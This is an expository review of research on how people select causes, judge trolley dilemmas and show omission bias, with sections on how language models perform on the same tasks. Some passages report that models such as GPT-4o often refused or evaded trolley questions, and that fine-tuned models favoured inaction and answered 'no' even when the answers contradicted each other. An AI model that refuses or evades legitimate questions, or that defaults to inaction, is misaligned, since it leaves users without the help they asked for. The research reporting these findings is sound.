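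Icard and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Suppose that events *C* and *A* both happened, and someone is judging how far *C* caused the outcome. On this account, the person imagines the situation repeatedly. *C* happens in a proportion *p* of these imagined situations, and *p* is higher the more normal *C* is. When the person imagines *C* not happening, they leave *A* as it was and check whether the outcome disappears, which tests whether *C* was necessary. When they imagine *C* happening, they imagine *A* afresh, with a probability *q* that depends on how normal *A* is, and check whether the outcome still occurs. This tests whether *C* was sufficient. The strength of *C* is the proportion of checks that it passes:

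strength = (1 − *p*) × necessity + *p* × sufficiency

People seem to think that a cause need only have been necessary in the actual circumstances, but that it should still have been sufficient if those circumstances had been slightly different.

If the outcome requires both events, removing *C* always prevents it, so necessity is 1. *C* is sufficient only when *A* also happens, so sufficiency is *q*, and the strength is (1 − *p*) + *pq*. If either event is enough, removing *C* doesn't prevent the outcome while *A* remains, so necessity is 0. Sufficiency is 1, so the strength is *p*.

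For the merry-go-round, let the normality of Billy's getting on be 0.1, because he broke a rule, and that of Suzy's sitting there 0.9.

| | Both children needed | Either child enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Suzy | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The left column matches the usual human answer. If Billy had permission and his normality were also 0.9, each child would score 0.91. Breaking the rule therefore raises his score slightly and cuts Suzy's sharply, which is supersession. The right column contains the prediction that when either event is enough, an abnormal event should seem less of a cause than a normal one. As far as Icard and colleagues knew, nobody had tested this.

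They tested it with two experiments, each of which recruited 480 people online. In one story a motion detector goes off, and in different versions it takes either two people in the room or only one. Suzy always follows the rules, while Billy either follows them or breaks them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The second experiment used statistical norms instead. The average ratings were:

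| Norm | Structure | Abnormal event | Normal event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The predicted reversal appeared for both kinds of norm. It was smaller than the familiar effect, and the second experiment excluded 110 participants who failed questions about the story, but the direction was the same in all four stories about prescriptive norms.

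The formula predicts the direction of a change in ratings better than its size. With the numbers used for the merry-go-round, Billy's score rises only from 0.91 to 0.99 when he breaks the rule, while the human ratings rose by more than two points on a seven-point scale. Other values of *p* and *q* would give a larger rise, but the experiments measured neither. Icard and colleagues say they did not test whether people imagine situations one after another, so some other process could produce the same ratings.

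The sampling account also predicts that the effects of two people's norm violations interact. If Suzy had no permission either, Billy's breaking the rule would raise his score from 0.19 to 0.91, a far bigger increase than when she had permission. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested the account further in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, and a 2022 paper by the same researchers reported this interaction.

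### Correlation across imagined situations

Quillien and Lucas keep the idea that people imagine alternatives, but give a different account of how people use them. They assume that people favour alternatives that are likely and close to what actually happened. People then judge *C* a cause to the extent that *C* and the outcome vary together across those alternatives. In many cases, this means computing a correlation.

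One example is a game in which a player draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins only if both balls are coloured. One ball in ten is green in the first box, and four in ten are blue in the second. Alice draws green and blue, and wins. If people imagined other rounds purely from the odds, winning would have a correlation of 0.61 with drawing green and 0.25 with drawing blue, so the rarer draw would seem the main cause. If they kept each draw as it was in half the imagined rounds, to stay close to what happened, the correlations would be 0.72 and 0.52. Icard's formula also puts green ahead, with 0.94 against 0.64. Both models also predict that blue would seem the main cause if one coloured ball were enough to win. In that case, the correlations based purely on the odds would be 0.36 for green and 0.88 for blue.

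Imagining several alternatives helps people choose among causes. The forest fire would not have happened without oxygen, so by that check alone oxygen looks as important as the lightning. People notice that oxygen is usually present without any fire only if they also imagine days without lightning. Quillien and Lucas follow earlier writers in suggesting that causal selection exists to find causes that will matter again in other situations, because knowing those causes helps people predict and prevent similar events.

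The models disagree about Alex's coin when either the coin or the dice could win the game. By Icard's formula, the coin's causal strength is its own normality, so the difficulty of the dice roll should make no difference, and Kominsky and colleagues found none. But the correlation between heads and winning, calculated from the odds alone, would rise from 0.12 with easy dice to 0.97 with hard ones. If people left each result as it was half the time, it would still rise from 0.10 to 0.64. Their result therefore favours Icard's formula, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

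Other evidence favours the correlation. An earlier version of that model outperformed its rivals on a detailed set of ratings that Adam Morris and colleagues published in 2019. Quillien and Lucas found that most existing data could not distinguish well between the theories, so they ran four new experiments. They report that their model fitted the results better than the alternatives.

All these models score each event separately, which may be too simple. *Plural causes* presents evidence that people can pick out several events together as the main cause. For example, someone might reasonably answer that the children's combined weight broke the horse, and separate ratings for Billy and Suzy would not capture that answer.

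### Simulating physical events

Tobias Gerstenberg tested his counterfactual simulation model with animations in which one ball knocks another towards a gate. Participants judged whether the first ball caused the second to go through. According to the model, people imagine the scene without the first ball. They can't predict the second ball's path exactly, so how sure they are that it would have missed varies. The surer they are, the more they call the first ball the cause. The ratings closely followed how sure other participants were that the second ball would have missed. In a 2017 eye-tracking study, people judging causation also looked along the path that the second ball would have taken without the first.

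This is unusually direct evidence that people consider counterfactuals when they judge causes, whereas in studies of written stories researchers infer it from ratings. The model can also handle preemption, because its first step checks whether removing an event would have changed the outcome in any detail. Without Suzy's stone, the bottle would have broken slightly later and from a different stone, while removing Billy's would have changed nothing. But the model in this form does not cover rule-breaking, which does not arise with balls on a table, so it cannot explain why people name the professor who took a pen as the cause.

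### Timing and omissions

The last basket in a close basketball game feels more like the cause of the win than an earlier one worth the same points. Taking away either basket would have cost the team the game, but counterfactual theories can still explain this preference if people find it easier to imagine the latest event going differently. In Icard's formula, that gives the recent event a lower *p*, which should make it more of a cause when every basket was needed and less of one when the team had points to spare. Paul Henne and colleagues reported this reversal in 2021, finding that people favoured the earlier event when either of two events was enough.

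People also tend to judge an action more of a cause than a failure to act. Henne and colleagues explained this in the same way in 2019, arguing that it is easier to imagine someone not doing what they did than doing one of the many things they left undone. Here too the preference reversed when either the action or the omission alone was enough for the outcome. This finding is about causal judgement, not about whether people judge harmful actions as morally worse than harmful omissions.

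Omissions create a further difficulty for the but-for test, because it counts too many of them as causes. If a houseplant dies after a flatmate forgets a promise to water it, it would have lived if the flatmate had watered it, but also if a neighbour or the prime minister had. Norms help narrow down these candidates. The plant dies only if nobody waters it, so the flatmate's omission and the neighbour's are both necessary. If the flatmate's omission has a normality of 0.1, because of the promise, and the neighbour's has 0.99, because neighbours rarely water other people's plants, Icard's formula gives the flatmate's omission a causal strength of nearly 1 and the neighbour's about 0.11.

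### Are people assigning blame?

Mark Alicke has long argued instead that people first want to blame someone and then adjust their causal judgement to fit. In his best-known story, a speeding driver has an accident. Participants rated the driver as more of a cause when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them. He drives equally fast and breaks the same law in both versions, so his motive seems to affect the judgement. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann make the related proposal that participants may take "Who caused the problem?" to mean "Who is accountable for it?", in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they think about causes.

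The reversal counts against both proposals. Billy should attract more blame when he breaks a rule than when he follows it, whether the detector needs one person or two. But when one person was enough, participants rated him as less of a cause if he broke the rule. A reluctance to blame people whose acts made no difference can't explain this, because Billy's act made no difference whether or not he followed the rule. Blame also has no obvious role in the game with the coin and the dice.

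Some of Icard's results look more like effects of blame, though. Among the stories in which both events were necessary, breaking a rule had the smallest effect in the one with a good outcome, where a car starts. Icard and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit, and they accept that blame could operate alongside the process in their model.

What the person knew is another possible sign of blame. Someone who could not have known about the rule on pens would deserve little blame for taking one, but the receptionist would be just as short of pens. In Knobe and Fraser's story she has emailed everyone, so the professor knows he is breaking the rule, and we cannot tell whether people are responding to the rule-breaking or to his knowledge of it. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, described agents' knowledge as an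 often neglected factor and controlled for it in experiments on unusual behaviour. A colleague who acts out of character can often foresee the result better than the others can, because they are behaving as usual and are easier to predict. In later experiments, published in 2021, Kirfel and Lagnado found that people no longer favoured the unusual agent as the cause when that agent had no such advantage.

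That result is hard to explain by the normality of an act alone, and the reversal is hard to explain by blame alone. Most plausibly, both processes contribute, in proportions that depend on the story. For example, a story about a cocaine user in a speeding car invites more blame than one about a roll of the dice.

### Testing language models on causes without norms

Researchers have also tested language models on causal problems from philosophy that don't involve norms. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) uses neuron diagrams, which David Lewis made popular. Circles stand for neurons that can fire, and lines show which neurons stimulate or block which others. In the best-known diagram, *C* makes *D* fire, and *D* makes *E* fire. *C* also blocks *B*, through which another neuron, *A*, would have made *E* fire. This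 is another case of preemption, because *E* would have fired without *C*, but the intuitive causes are *C* and *D*.

The researchers described 25 such diagrams in words and asked each model whether the last neuron fires and what causes it to fire or not. GPT-3.5 identified the causes correctly in one diagram, and GPT-4 in 13. In February 2025, the researchers tested three newer models, which had to name only the earliest causes and answer briefly.

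| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The change in instructions makes it unsafe to compare these scores with GPT-4's. Vervoort and Nikolaev suggest it may partly explain why o3-mini did so badly. Each score in the table also comes from only 25 diagrams.

GPT-4's explanations are more informative than its score. On the preemption diagram, it named the right causes but wrote that *A* had blocked *B*, when *C* had. On a harder diagram, where *E* fires unless *F* does, it correctly worked out that *F* does not fire, but then concluded that *E* does not fire either. This is a mistake in following the rules, made before any difficult question about causation arises, but the score does not distinguish it from a real disagreement about what a cause is.

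The answer key is open to question too. Vervoort and Nikolaev took some diagrams from a standard book by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, and for these they used the answers that Paul and Hall consider intuitive. For the rest, they used their own judgement. They then devised a definition to fit all 25. To test whether *C* caused *E* under this definition, one imagines *C* silent but keeps *B* blocked, much as Halpern holds Billy's stone at a miss. They suspect that the average person would struggle to match the models' scores, but they tested no human participants.

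*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) tests necessity and sufficiency directly, using arithmetic. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a condition, given that both were present. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the condition would have produced the outcome, given that both were absent. In the paper's simplest problem, the condition is that a number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 3, and the outcome is that it is divisible by 6. Every number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, so the probability of necessity is 1. About half of the numbers not divisible by 3 are even, and these would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3, so the probability of sufficiency is about 0.5.

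To estimate the same two probabilities for a model, the researchers asked it direct questions and counterfactual ones, in which it had to suppose that a number was divisible by 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearly perfect on the direct questions, but its error rate on the counterfactual ones exceeded 25%. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 for necessity and 0.505 for sufficiency, the only case in which a model came very close to both true values. On two harder problems, one about whether the sum of three numbers is even and one about sharing sweets at a party, none of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched both values. Contradictions between a model's direct and counterfactual answers also produced some negative estimates, which are impossible for probabilities.

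Small mistakes can change the method's estimates a lot. When González and Nori altered 5% of the correct counterfactual answers at random, the estimate for necessity fell from 1 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The questions are also peculiar because they involve impossible counterfactuals, such as 10 being divisible by 3, whereas Suzy could have kept hold of her stone. A model might do badly on such questions and still handle counterfactuals about stones and pens.

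Neither study can show whether a model selects causes as people do, because selection depends on norms and neither study varies them. The vignettes that Nie and colleagues gave to models do vary norms, but the reversal would be a more demanding test than the usual stories in which both events are necessary. A model could learn from ordinary text that people who break rules are often named as causes, and it would then rate a rule-breaking Billy as more of a cause than a rule-following one in every version. Human participants did so only when the outcome required both people.

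## Means, side effects and intention in moral judgement

Most people think it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley on to a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Far fewer think it is permissible to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even when nothing else would stop it. In both cases the agent saves five people and causes one death, so neither the number of deaths nor who caused them can explain the difference.

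In the loop case, the side track curves back and rejoins the main one. The trolley would still kill the five if a man standing on the loop were not there to stop it with his body. The agent only turns a switch, as in the original case, but the rescue now depends on the trolley hitting the man. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to these three cases. In every country people accepted the switch most readily, then the loop, then the footbridge, although overall willingness to sacrifice one person varied a good deal between countries.

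### Four features of a harmful act

*Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen and colleagues, 2014) used a refined set of dilemmas to confirm that four factors affect people's answers, including whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Hitting the man on the loop is a means of saving the five. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. Participants were more willing to cause harm as a side effect than as a means.

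Participants were also less willing to cause harm through personal force, where the agent's own effort acts directly on the victim. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* compares a driver who swerves into an old lady with one who swerves into a scaffold, which collapses and kills her. In the footbridge case, the equivalent change would be to drop the man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him, since his body stops the trolley either way.

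Harm can also be avoidable or inevitable. Suppose that killing one member of a group of five would save the other four. If the agent does nothing, the victim lives in the avoidable version, but all five die in the inevitable version. Participants were more willing to kill when the harm was inevitable.

The last factor is whether the sacrifice saves only other people or the agent too. Participants were more willing to sacrifice someone when their own life was at stake, though many moral theories give an agent's own survival no extra weight.

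### Means and side effects as causal graphs

Causal graphs make the difference between a means and a side effect exact.

| Role of the harm | Structure | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Means | chain | action → harm → good outcome |
| Side effect | common cause | harm ← action → good outcome |

In the chain, the action causes the good outcome through the harm, so preventing the harm would also prevent the good outcome. In the common-cause graph, the action causes the harm and the good outcome separately, so the good outcome would still occur without the harm. Adding a second cause of the harm that the agent cannot prevent makes the harm inevitable. The graphs don't represent personal force, because pushing someone and dropping them through a trapdoor produce the same chain.

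### An unconscious moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail explains the trolley judgements by analogy with language. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Noam Chomsky argued that the capacity for language and some of its structure are innate, and that each culture develops its own grammar within those limits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser apply the same idea to morality.

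Mikhail argues that people unconsciously follow rules that include the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy. The doctrine forbids intending harm, even as a means to a good end, but can permit harm that one merely foresees if the good is great enough. It therefore permits turning the trolley in the switch case and forbids the sacrifice in the other two.

People do not treat the loop and the footbridge alike, which is a problem for the theory. A defender can reply that the grammar contains other rules and might also forbid battery, which includes touching people without their consent. Someone who pushes the man commits battery before the trolley arrives, but someone at a switch touches nobody. This would explain the order of the three cases, but each added rule makes the theory easier to fit to any result.

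The claim that the grammar is innate is harder to defend. An innate grammar should produce the same order of cases in every country, but norms that many societies share could also produce it. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* notes that Awad and colleagues attributed the order to basic cognitive processes without supporting evidence.

### Emotion and calculation

The psychologist Joshua Greene has a different explanation, called dual-process theory. He proposes that the thought of harming someone at close quarters triggers a fast emotional response against it, while slower, deliberate reasoning weighs costs and benefits. On this account, most people accept turning a switch because it triggers little emotion and they compare the number of lives, but reject pushing a man because their emotional response is stronger than that reasoning. In a 2008 experiment, Greene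 and colleagues gave participants a second mental task while they judged dilemmas. The second task slowed their judgements in favour of sacrificing someone, but not their judgements against it.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, cite Mikhail's finding that people judge the loop less permissible than the switch. Personal force can't explain this difference, because the agent uses none in either case. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* adds that personal force fails to explain some other results, and that it may matter more whether the agent deflects an existing threat onto someone new. That would distinguish the switch from the footbridge, but not from the loop, where the agent also deflects the trolley.

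Greene and colleagues answered this kind of objection in 2009 by varying intention and personal force separately. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that, in such a comparison, people judged harm least acceptable when the agent both intended it and inflicted it by personal force. Dual-process theory can accommodate this if the emotional response is strongest to that combination. People would then have to work out what the agent intended before the emotion arises, which makes the theory more like its rivals.

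### Working out what someone intended

Neither account explains how people recognise an intention, which they can't observe. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. Observers will judge this action more harshly if they think its aim was to hit the person than if they think its aim was to answer a question.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled how people infer an agent's intentions. They represent the agent's decision as an influence diagram, which is a causal graph that also includes the agent's choices and the value of each outcome to the agent. They assume that the agent picks the plan with the highest expected value. To test whether the agent intended an outcome, they use an idea from Halpern and Pearl's work on causation: they delete that outcome from the diagram and check whether the agent would still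 choose the same plan.

In the switch case, if the five people were not in danger, the agent would have no reason to turn the trolley, so saving them is intended. If nobody were on the side track, the agent would still turn the trolley, so the death of the person there is a side effect. In the loop case, the trolley stops only if it hits the man, so the plan depends on hitting him but not on his dying. On this account, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

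To predict permissibility, the model combines a score for intention and a score for lives saved, both between 0 and 1:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

An action that saves five people but results in one death has a lives score of about 0.77. If an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent intended harm, the model's permissibility is 0.84. If the observer thinks the chance is 95%, permissibility falls to 0.16, although the same number of people live and die.

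The model gets the loop case right only if being hit by the trolley counts as harm in itself, which seems reasonable. If only death counted, the agent in the loop case would intend no more harm than the agent in the switch case. Even someone who pushed the man off the footbridge could say that they needed only his body on the track, not his death.

Knobe's chairman case is a more serious problem. The chairman's plan would have been the same if the new program had been harmless, so by the deletion test he did not intend the harm. Yet most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect is good, most do not say that he brought it about intentionally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people sometimes make the moral judgement first and that it then affects their judgement of intention. If so, intention cannot simply be an input to moral judgement,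 which is also a problem for the doctrine of double effect.

One possible reply is that a person can bring about a foreseen consequence intentionally without intending it, a distinction Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. They asked participants whether an agent called Hank threw the switch "in order to" kill someone. By that standard, the chairman did not intend the harm, because he did not start his program in order to damage the environment. This answers the objection as it applies to the word "intentionally", but moral disapproval might still affect answers to questions about a person's aims.

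In the experiment, 100 participants judged 11 versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. When Hank saved his brother, participants inferred that he valued loved ones more than strangers. They thought it most likely that he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.97. This shows that the model captures how people infer motives from numbers and relationships, but it is little evidence about harm used as a means, because the harm was a side effect in all 11 versions. For the loop, the researchers relied on Mikhail's published finding. They did not model the footbridge, and since their model has no term for personal force, it would presumably treat a push like the loop.

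### OffTheRails: writing dilemmas from a template

Psychologists write most vignettes by hand, which keeps the number small. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write them from causal graphs, and called the collection OffTheRails. For each scenario, GPT-4 filled in a template with a character, an opportunity to act, a good outcome and a harm that the action requires. It also supplied two other causes of the harm, one that the character could prevent and an outside one that nobody could.

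The researchers then combined these pieces into eight versions of each story, covering every combination of means or side effect, avoidable or inevitable harm, and acting or failing to act. The 50 scenarios produced 400 items. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, but the work will temporarily close a popular recreational space. In the avoidable versions, the space stays open if Noor does not renovate, while in the inevitable versions, a city construction order closes it anyway.

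GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both kinds of story in one response. The researchers therefore had to request each kind separately and supervise that stage. GPT-4 could then produce the other variations without supervision.

Their first experiment checked that the harms and benefits were well matched, because severe harm can mask the effects of other factors. Eighty participants rated events from ten scenarios on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). They rated mild harms 1.42 points higher than severe ones, and mild benefits 0.69 points lower than great ones. The ratings did not differ credibly between means and side-effect stories, so worse harms in the means stories are unlikely to explain any later difference in permissibility.

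The second experiment used only the mild versions. One hundred participants each read 16 items and rated whether the character's behaviour was permissible and whether the character intended the harm. The table gives the differences in average ratings, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
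| Avoidable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |

Participants judged harm less permissible, and more likely to be intended, when it was a means rather than a side effect and when it was avoidable. Whether the character acted or failed to act had no clear effect. Fränken and colleagues describe their effects as rather weak. They suggest that participants may have assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not, which would make the "avoidable" harm seem less avoidable.

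The means stories may also not be clear cases of means. Noor would still have renovated the park if residents could have kept using it during the work. By Kleiman-Weiner's test, closing the park was therefore a side effect, even in the version that calls it a means. Participants who saw it this way would have had little reason to judge the two versions differently.

Fränken and colleagues also gave the ten scenarios to two language models, collecting 20 answers per item from GPT-4 and five from Claude 2.1. Like people, both models rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Their ratings correlated positively with people's, but less strongly for intention, where the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

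These results do not show that the models recognised the causal structure. The means stories contain the words "as a means to", which a model could associate with disapproval without working out what depends on what. This explanation is more plausible because GPT-4 had trouble writing the two kinds of story.

### Newer models on the trolley cases

Greene's theory suggests that reasoning models, which are trained to produce a chain of thought before they answer, should accept more sacrifices if deliberation favours counting lives. Consistent with this prediction, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini endorsed sacrificing one person more often than GPT-4o did.

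*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated their test with four OpenAI models and four wordings. GPT-4o answered yes to "Should I pull the lever?" only 14% of the time, but most of its other answers were refusals or evasions. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o said yes at least 99% of the time, and the reasoning models no longer said yes more often than it did.

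The results for the footbridge case were less consistent. With the scenario described in full, answers from the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 approved of pushing the man 71% and 43% of the time, while those from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. When the question was whether pushing him was permissible, the approval rate fell to 9% for o3 and rose to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's approval rate for pulling the lever also dropped from 30% to 14% in nine days, although neither the prompt nor the listed model version had changed.

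Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off within the same model. Across 100 scenarios and five models, this changed between 1% and 9% of each model's verdicts. The ethical theory that the models named in support changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. With reasoning off, or at its minimum for Gemini, their verdicts on the three trolley cases fell into three patterns:

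| Models | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | What would produce this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | yes | no | no | rejecting harm as a means |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5 | yes | yes | no | rejecting personal force |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | yes | yes | counting lives |

All five models accepted the switch, three accepted the loop and one accepted the footbridge, so as a group they put the cases in the same order as people do. But each verdict is based on only three answers to one wording of the case, and Himmelreich's results show how much a different wording might change the verdict. Madur also warns that the models may have memorised the usual answers, because these cases have appeared in so many textbooks and blogs.

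*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) also concluded that models treat personal force and intention as morally important, as people do. A language model has no body and presumably feels no revulsion at the thought of pushing someone, so Greene's explanation of the human pattern is unlikely to apply to models. They more likely learned the pattern from human writing or from later training on human feedback.

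Models show a similar reluctance to cause direct harm in tests that go beyond the famous cases. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave 90 dilemmas to ten fairly small models. Nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm when they weren't told which principle should come first. However, Singh and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers as decisions to do nothing, so in the footbridge case these look the same as principled objections to pushing. Discussion can weaken the reluctance. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models that deliberated in groups became more willing to accept harm in personal dilemmas, but not significantly so in impersonal ones.

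In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the factors independently, so that harm used as a means didn't always involve pushing someone. When they presented the dilemmas as text, most models, like people, were less likely to act if the harm was a means. But most were also less likely to act if acting would benefit them, whereas the participants in *Moral judgment reloaded* were more willing to cause harm when their own lives were at stake.

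The researchers then showed the models the same dilemmas as pictures with the text embedded in them. They measured effects on a log-odds scale, where negative numbers indicate less willingness to act. The effect of harm being a means went from −0.42 to +0.06 for Llama 3.2 90B, and the effect of self-benefit went from −0.17 to +0.46 for LLaVA. Misreading is unlikely to be the cause, because all the models could transcribe the embedded text almost perfectly.

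## Harm by action and harm by inaction

Refusing to push the man off the footbridge also means doing nothing, so someone may refuse because they object to using him as a means or to pushing him, or simply because they prefer not to get involved. Psychologists use the term omission bias both for a preference for inaction regardless of the outcome and for the tendency to judge harm by action as worse than equal harm by inaction.

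### The human finding and the dispute about it

In 1991, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron published the best-known demonstration that people often judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. In one story, a tennis player called John has dinner with his opponent the night before a final. John knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the salad dressing, and plans to recommend the dressing to make him ill. In one ending, John recommends it. In the other, the opponent orders it before John can speak, and John keeps quiet. His aim and the result are the same, but many participants judged him more harshly when he made the recommendation. Participants who judged harmful omissions more leniently also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

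A year earlier, Ilana Ritov and Baron had asked people about vaccinating a child when the vaccine itself could kill. Many were reluctant even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill the child than the disease was.

Baron and his colleagues think this is a sensible rule of thumb applied too widely. People who cause harm usually have worse motives than people who let it happen, so judging them more harshly generally makes sense, but John's motive is equally bad in both endings. Many philosophers reply that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot argued that a driver rushing to save five people may leave someone else to die on the way, but may not run over a person blocking the road.

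James Rachels disagreed in 1975, using two cases in which a man will inherit money if his young cousin dies. In the first, the man drowns the child in the bath. In the second, the man plans to do the same, but finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, and watches him die. Most people find the two men equally bad. The cases show that the difference between doing and allowing doesn't always matter, though not that it never does. Foot's argument gives little support to refusing the vaccine, because the same child bears both risks, so vaccinating doesn't harm one person to help another.

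The human effect doesn't appear in every set of stories. In OffTheRails, the dilemmas that Fränken and colleagues generated from templates, participants rated harm by action 0.08 points *more* permissible than harm by inaction (95% credible interval 0.02 to 0.15). This difference is tiny, but it is the opposite of what omission bias predicts.

One possible explanation is that OffTheRails varied whether the harm was inevitable separately from whether the character acted. Spranca and colleagues had found that people are lenient towards omissions partly because the harm usually has another obvious cause and would have happened without the person. In OffTheRails, omissions no longer had this advantage. The harms were also mild, such as the temporary closure of a park, so participants may have had little reason to care how they came about. The experiment did not test either explanation.

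### Inaction, outcomes and the word "no"

A standard trolley question can't isolate a preference for inaction, because someone who says "yes" to pulling the lever is also choosing to act and to save more lives. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, found o1-mini more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person. This may be because o1-mini gave more weight to the number of lives, but it could also have been more inclined to recommend action or to say "yes".

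Psychologists have met the same problem in studying people. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes a solution by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues called the CNI model, which separately estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and general preference for inaction. This requires several versions of each dilemma that vary whether the action is beneficial and whether a norm forbids or requires it.

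Paired framing is a simpler method, which Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, illustrate with an injured deer. A driver has hit the deer, and a friend who knows how to euthanize it humanely is standing by. In the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend euthanize the deer. In the omission frame, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. Doing nothing leaves the deer suffering in the action frame but leads to its death in the omission frame. There are four possible pairs of answers:

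| Have the friend do it? | Stop the friend? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | consistently prefers euthanasia |
| no | yes | consistently prefers no euthanasia |
| no | no | prefers inaction (omission bias) |
| yes | yes | prefers action (action bias) |

This separates a preference for an outcome from a preference for inaction. It doesn't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because "no" means inaction in both frames. Two more questions, in which "yes" means doing nothing, would tell them apart:

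| Question | Wants euthanasia | Prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | yes | no | no |
| Will you leave your friend waiting? | no | yes | no |
| Will you stop your friend? | no | no | no |
| Will you let your friend go ahead? | yes | yes | no |

It is also debatable whether answering "no" in both of the original frames is a bias. Lee and colleagues assume that anyone who applies a moral theory consistently will favour the same outcome in both frames. That is true of a utilitarian, who looks only at total well-being. But someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die could consistently refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere with a friend who has decided on it. Lee and colleagues do say that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better.

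### Four models compared with people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies in which models advised on realistic dilemmas or emulated people's decisions in them. Dolan (2025) describes the studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct with 285 people from a representative US sample. It used 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

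In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. They did so whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so strict respect for rules can't explain the result.

According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people given problems about self-interest chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. A preference for altruism combined with a preference for inaction would produce this pattern, because both favor staying in the job but they conflict when helping requires action.

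Later studies also varied the wording. In an example from 404 Media, a person is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether to leave the call and help, and the other is whether to stay on it rather than help. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction that a preference for inaction can't justify, because staying on the call is the same behaviour in both questions.

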